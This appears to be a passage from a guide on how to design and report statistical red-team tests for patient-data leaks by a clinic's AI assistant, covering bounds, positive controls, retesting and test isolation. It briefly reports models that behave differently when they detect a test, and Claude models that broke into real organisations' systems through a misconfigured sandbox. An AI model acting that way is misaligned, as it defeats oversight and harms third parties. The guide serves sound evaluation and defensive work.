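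When a report makes a claim about part of a test, the bound depends on the number of records in that part. If 60 of the 300 records belong to oncology patients, the bound for oncology alone is 4.9%. If the laboratory uses the skilled outsider's full budget of 1,000 messages on only 30 records, the bound at that budget is 9.5%, however many records it tested with 100 messages.

The bound also assumes that the judge catches every leak. If it catches only 90%, testers should divide the bound by 0.9, which gives 1.1% for 300 records.

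### When the records resemble each other

Suppose the laboratory wrote its 300 records in 30 groups of ten, and each group has the same department and the same style of note. If one record in a group resists an attack, the others probably resist it for the same reason, so they add less information than ten unrelated records would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For groups of m records it is:

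design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the results for two records in the same group. At 0 the results are unrelated, and at 1 either every record in the group leaks or none does. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 records count as roughly 300/1.9, or 158, independent records. Using 158 in the formula raises the upper bound to about 1.9%.

That figure is an approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting an adjusted sample size into an exact formula, because the design effect only corrects a variance. The paper, a July preprint from a security company's research group, APIsec Research Labs, deals mainly with harmful output, but its statistics also apply to leaks. Kaur recommends modelling the groups directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own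 leak rate. At the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.4%. If ρ were 1, the laboratory would have only 30 independent results and a bound of 9.5%.

The laboratory can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every record has the same result and there is no variation to measure. It could estimate ρ roughly from the November leaks, or report the bound for several plausible values.

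### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

The upper bound isn't the probability that the product is bad. To work out that probability, the clinic also needs a starting belief, which it then updates with a likelihood ratio. Kaur compares two possible leak rates and divides the probability of a clean result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n

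A ratio of 1 means that the result favours neither rate, and a ratio near zero means that it strongly favours the lower one. Kaur uses 520 trials, the number of harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set, and expresses the ratio in bits as the absolute value of its base-2 logarithm.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Evidence for the lower rate | Belief in the higher rate, starting from 50% |
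|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 3.78 bits | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.38 bits | 44% |

Each row compares a leak rate with half that rate, but the second pair is much harder to tell apart because a clean result is likely at either rate. A system with a 0.1% leak rate has a 59% chance of passing all 520 trials, and one with a 0.05% rate has a 77% chance.

The clinic's 300 clean records provide about 2.2 bits of evidence for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one an 18% chance. Kaur's decision rule is to approve a system if the odds that it is the worse kind are no more than 1/L, where L is the loss from wrongly approving it divided by the loss from delaying it needlessly. Odds of 18 to 82 meet this rule only if L is below about 4.5.

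If a leak would be 100 times as bad for the clinic as a delay, the clinic needs 915 clean records to distinguish a 1% leak rate from a 0.5% rate, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

Running more prompts becomes impractical when leaks are very rare. Kaur calculates that when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials won't halve the odds in that rate's favour. Better evidence has to come from other kinds of checks. In the clinic, for example, engineers could check the record search's access rule directly.

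### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

The calculation also works for skilled human attackers. Let q_unsafe be the probability that their procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q_safe the probability that it appears to succeed against a safe one. The likelihood ratio for one failed attack is (1 − q_unsafe)/(1 − q_safe). If q_unsafe is 90% and q_safe is 10%, the ratio is 1/9, so one failed attack gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is safe.

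If the procedure has a 90% chance of succeeding against either kind of system, the ratio of failure probabilities is 1, so a failure provides no evidence about which kind it faced. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five independent failures provide only 2.92 bits of evidence. This is why Kaur argues that an attack's success rate is a poor guide to what its failure proves.

A leakage test can record a successful attack on a safe system if its scoring rule counts lucky guesses. A test is just as uninformative if its attack never works. If an old list of questions gets nothing from any current assistant, leaky and safe assistants are about equally likely to pass. A vendor's assistant could pass such a test every month while leaking information to anyone who asked a newer question.

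Testers can estimate q_unsafe with a positive control, which is a system they know to be leaky. The clinic could ask vendor A for a copy whose record search ignores who is logged in, and have the testers attack it and the real product without knowing which is which. If they get nothing from the leaky copy, their failure against the real product means little. The flaw should be about as hard to find as the ones the clinic is worried about, because testers who find an obvious flaw could still miss a subtle one. To estimate q_safe, they can attack a copy that holds no patient records. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models suitable as positive controls, but almost none report how often their attacks succeed on them.

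Even a good control can mislead if the product detects the test and behaves more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Using realistic records and ordinary accounts makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

### What counts as an independent trial

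All of these figures depend on counting trials correctly. An adaptive expert who sends 100 messages has run one trial. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour. An independent repeat starts over with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over.

The clinic can treat each record as one trial for the curious patient, provided that the testers don't carry lessons between records. The skilled outsider is allowed to carry them over. If he fails on all 300 records, he may have failed every time because he never thought of the question that works. The laboratory therefore has the result of only one campaign, not 300, as evidence of whether another expert would get in. Even if five separate teams all failed, the 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

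Skilled testers may also find a rare weakness much faster than a long series of independent prompts would. If someone showed that adaptive testing does this reliably, Kaur's limit for very rare failures wouldn't hold. The paper calls this the most important open question about its results.

### How to word a pass

A pass should contain enough detail that nobody can apply it to a different adversary or product. For the invented December test, the laboratory could write:

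> Between 7 and 18 December 2026, six testers tried to obtain the appointment dates of 300 fictitious patients from vendor A's assistant (model snapshot of 3 September, system prompt version 15, other settings attached). Each tester acted as a logged-in patient, knew the target's name, sent up to 100 messages per record and saw only the chat text. They obtained none of the dates. For similar records, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 1.0% if the results are independent, and up to about 1.9% if results within the same group of ten records have a correlation of 0.1. The test did not cover email, letters, reply times or staff accounts.

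A certificate describing the assistant as "safe" would omit all of these limits. A clinic manager might rely on it for the receptionists' version, which nobody tested, or for a model the vendor installs in January. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations more modestly, as "additional evidence for claims" about a model. The clinic can combine that evidence with its own checks of the access rules.

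The restriction to "similar records" is important because, as Kaur points out, a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind unless there is some reason to connect the two. Suppose vendor A's assistant leaks only when a patient has two appointments on the same day. Testing 3,000 more fictitious patients with one appointment each won't reveal the fault. Kaur compared the prompts in two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, however, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

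The count also needs a clear unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, although responses are what users receive. In nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

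Some testing can't support a percentage. If experts explore a product freely, with no fixed targets or budget, they can describe what they tried but have no rate to put a bound on. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of it as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests.

### What one leak proves

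A finding that the system leaks needs far fewer qualifications than a pass. One correct date out of 300 could be a lucky guess, since a random working day is right about once in 250 tries. To check, testers can change the date in that patient's record and repeat the attack in a fresh conversation. If the assistant now gives the new date, luck is very unlikely to explain it, and the testers have shown that this adversary can get the date from that version of the product.

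Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for a reproduced failure at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a failure when the system can't produce one. With a one-in-250 chance of guessing the new date, the ratio is 250, or about 8 bits of evidence. But one reproduced leak doesn't show how many other records are exposed. A clean result is only weak evidence that the system can't leak, because a system with a rare leak will also pass most tests.

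Kaur also claims in the abstract that a clean result can outweigh a single reproduced failure. This claim concerns which of two leak rates the evidence supports, not whether the system leaks. In 520 trials, about five failures would be expected at a leak rate of 1%, so one failure is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%, and no failures is stronger evidence for the lower rate. Vendor A couldn't use this argument to dismiss a confirmed leak.

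### When to test again

A pass applies to the version that the laboratory tested, and some changes should trigger a new test.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model snapshot | The model may refuse less often or follow different instructions | Every adversary profile, with adaptive testers |
| New system prompt | Wording affects both direct leaks and hints | Every route through the model |
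| New tool | Information has another way out | Routes through the tool, for everyone who can see its output |
| New data source | The system holds more secrets, or reads text that outsiders can write | Leaks from the source and instructions hidden in it |
| Newly published attack | The adversary has improved although the product hasn't changed | The attack and variations on it |

A change to the access rules or a higher message limit should also trigger a new test, because a higher limit gives the adversary a larger budget than the laboratory tested.

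The size of the new test depends on how large an increase the clinic needs to catch. The earlier formula for the number of attempts also gives the number of records to test. If an update raises the leak rate to 5%, a test of 59 independent records has a 95% chance of finding at least one leak. If the rate rises to 1%, the clinic needs 299 records for the same chance. It could run the small test after every minor update and the large one after a new snapshot.

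The laboratory can combine results only if the product stayed the same. Two clean tests of an unchanged assistant, each with 300 different records, lower the bound to 0.5%. If vendor A installed a new model between them, only the second test applies to the current product.

Repeated testing also lets vendors choose the result they like. A product with a 1% leak rate passes a 300-record test about 5% of the time. If the vendor orders ten such tests with fresh records, it has about a 40% chance of at least one pass to advertise. Reports should therefore list every earlier test of the same version, including those the vendor paid for privately.

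Vendors don't always announce their updates. The clinic's contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes. The clinic should also rerun a short, fixed list of tests every week to detect unannounced changes, and give each pass an expiry date.

### Public and held-out test items

A new test shouldn't simply reuse the old material, because public test items lose their value once developers train on them. Developers can do this by accident when they collect the items along with other text from the web.

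A program can generate 300 new patient records for a leakage test from the same template, but writing new attacks takes skilled people. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep held-out collections of attacks under controlled access, and that reports give the difference in success between known attacks and kinds of attack the developer has not seen. If vendor A's assistant leaked nothing to 100 published attacks but nine records to 100 held-out ones, its developers might have trained it on the published set, or the held-out attacks might be stronger. Testers could check by running both sets on an older model finished before either set existed.

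Keeping test items secret makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could identify the harmless and borderline requests in another team's test only because they could read them. With a held-out set, outsiders and vendors have to trust whoever keeps the items, because outsiders can't check whether the targets are fair or the judge scored correctly, and a vendor that fails can't reproduce the result.

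The keeper can reduce this problem by publishing the scoring rule, the template for the records and a few sample attacks, and by letting an independent reviewer read the rest. Before the test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the collection, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone edited it. When the keeper later releases the retired attacks, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones it used. The keeper should retire attacks sooner if a vendor could have recorded them on its own servers.

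### Checking the test environment

In 2026, AI models reached real systems from several cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every access path beforehand would have helped. The review missed a set of runs with internet access, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident among them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one fictional company in its tests had the same name as a real web domain, and puts such incidents at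 fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) confirms that the company's models also reached a real website from an Irregular test. It describes a UK AI Security Institute incident separately because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access.

A copy of the clinic's assistant could likewise have a working email account or a connection to the real diary. Before each test, the laboratory should try to reach the internet, outside email addresses and the live patient database from inside the test environment, and confirm that every attempt fails. Irregular also recommends checking before each run that fictional names still don't match real ones, because people keep registering new domains. Isolation can also cause a false pass. If the test network silently blocks all email, the email route will look closed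 even though it is open in the real product. The laboratory therefore needs a dummy mail server that accepts and stores whatever the assistant sends.

The laboratory should keep a dated record of each run. A commentary in SC Media recommends including the version of the test software, the network rules actually in force, the list of targets, the model and safeguard settings, and a reference to the stored evidence. It argues that a contract promising an isolated environment is no help if the environment turns out not to be isolated. If someone finds a fault three months later, the laboratory can use these records to identify the affected tests, then withdraw their passes or repeat them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to verify and strengthen containment after an incident before they let AI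 agents run again.
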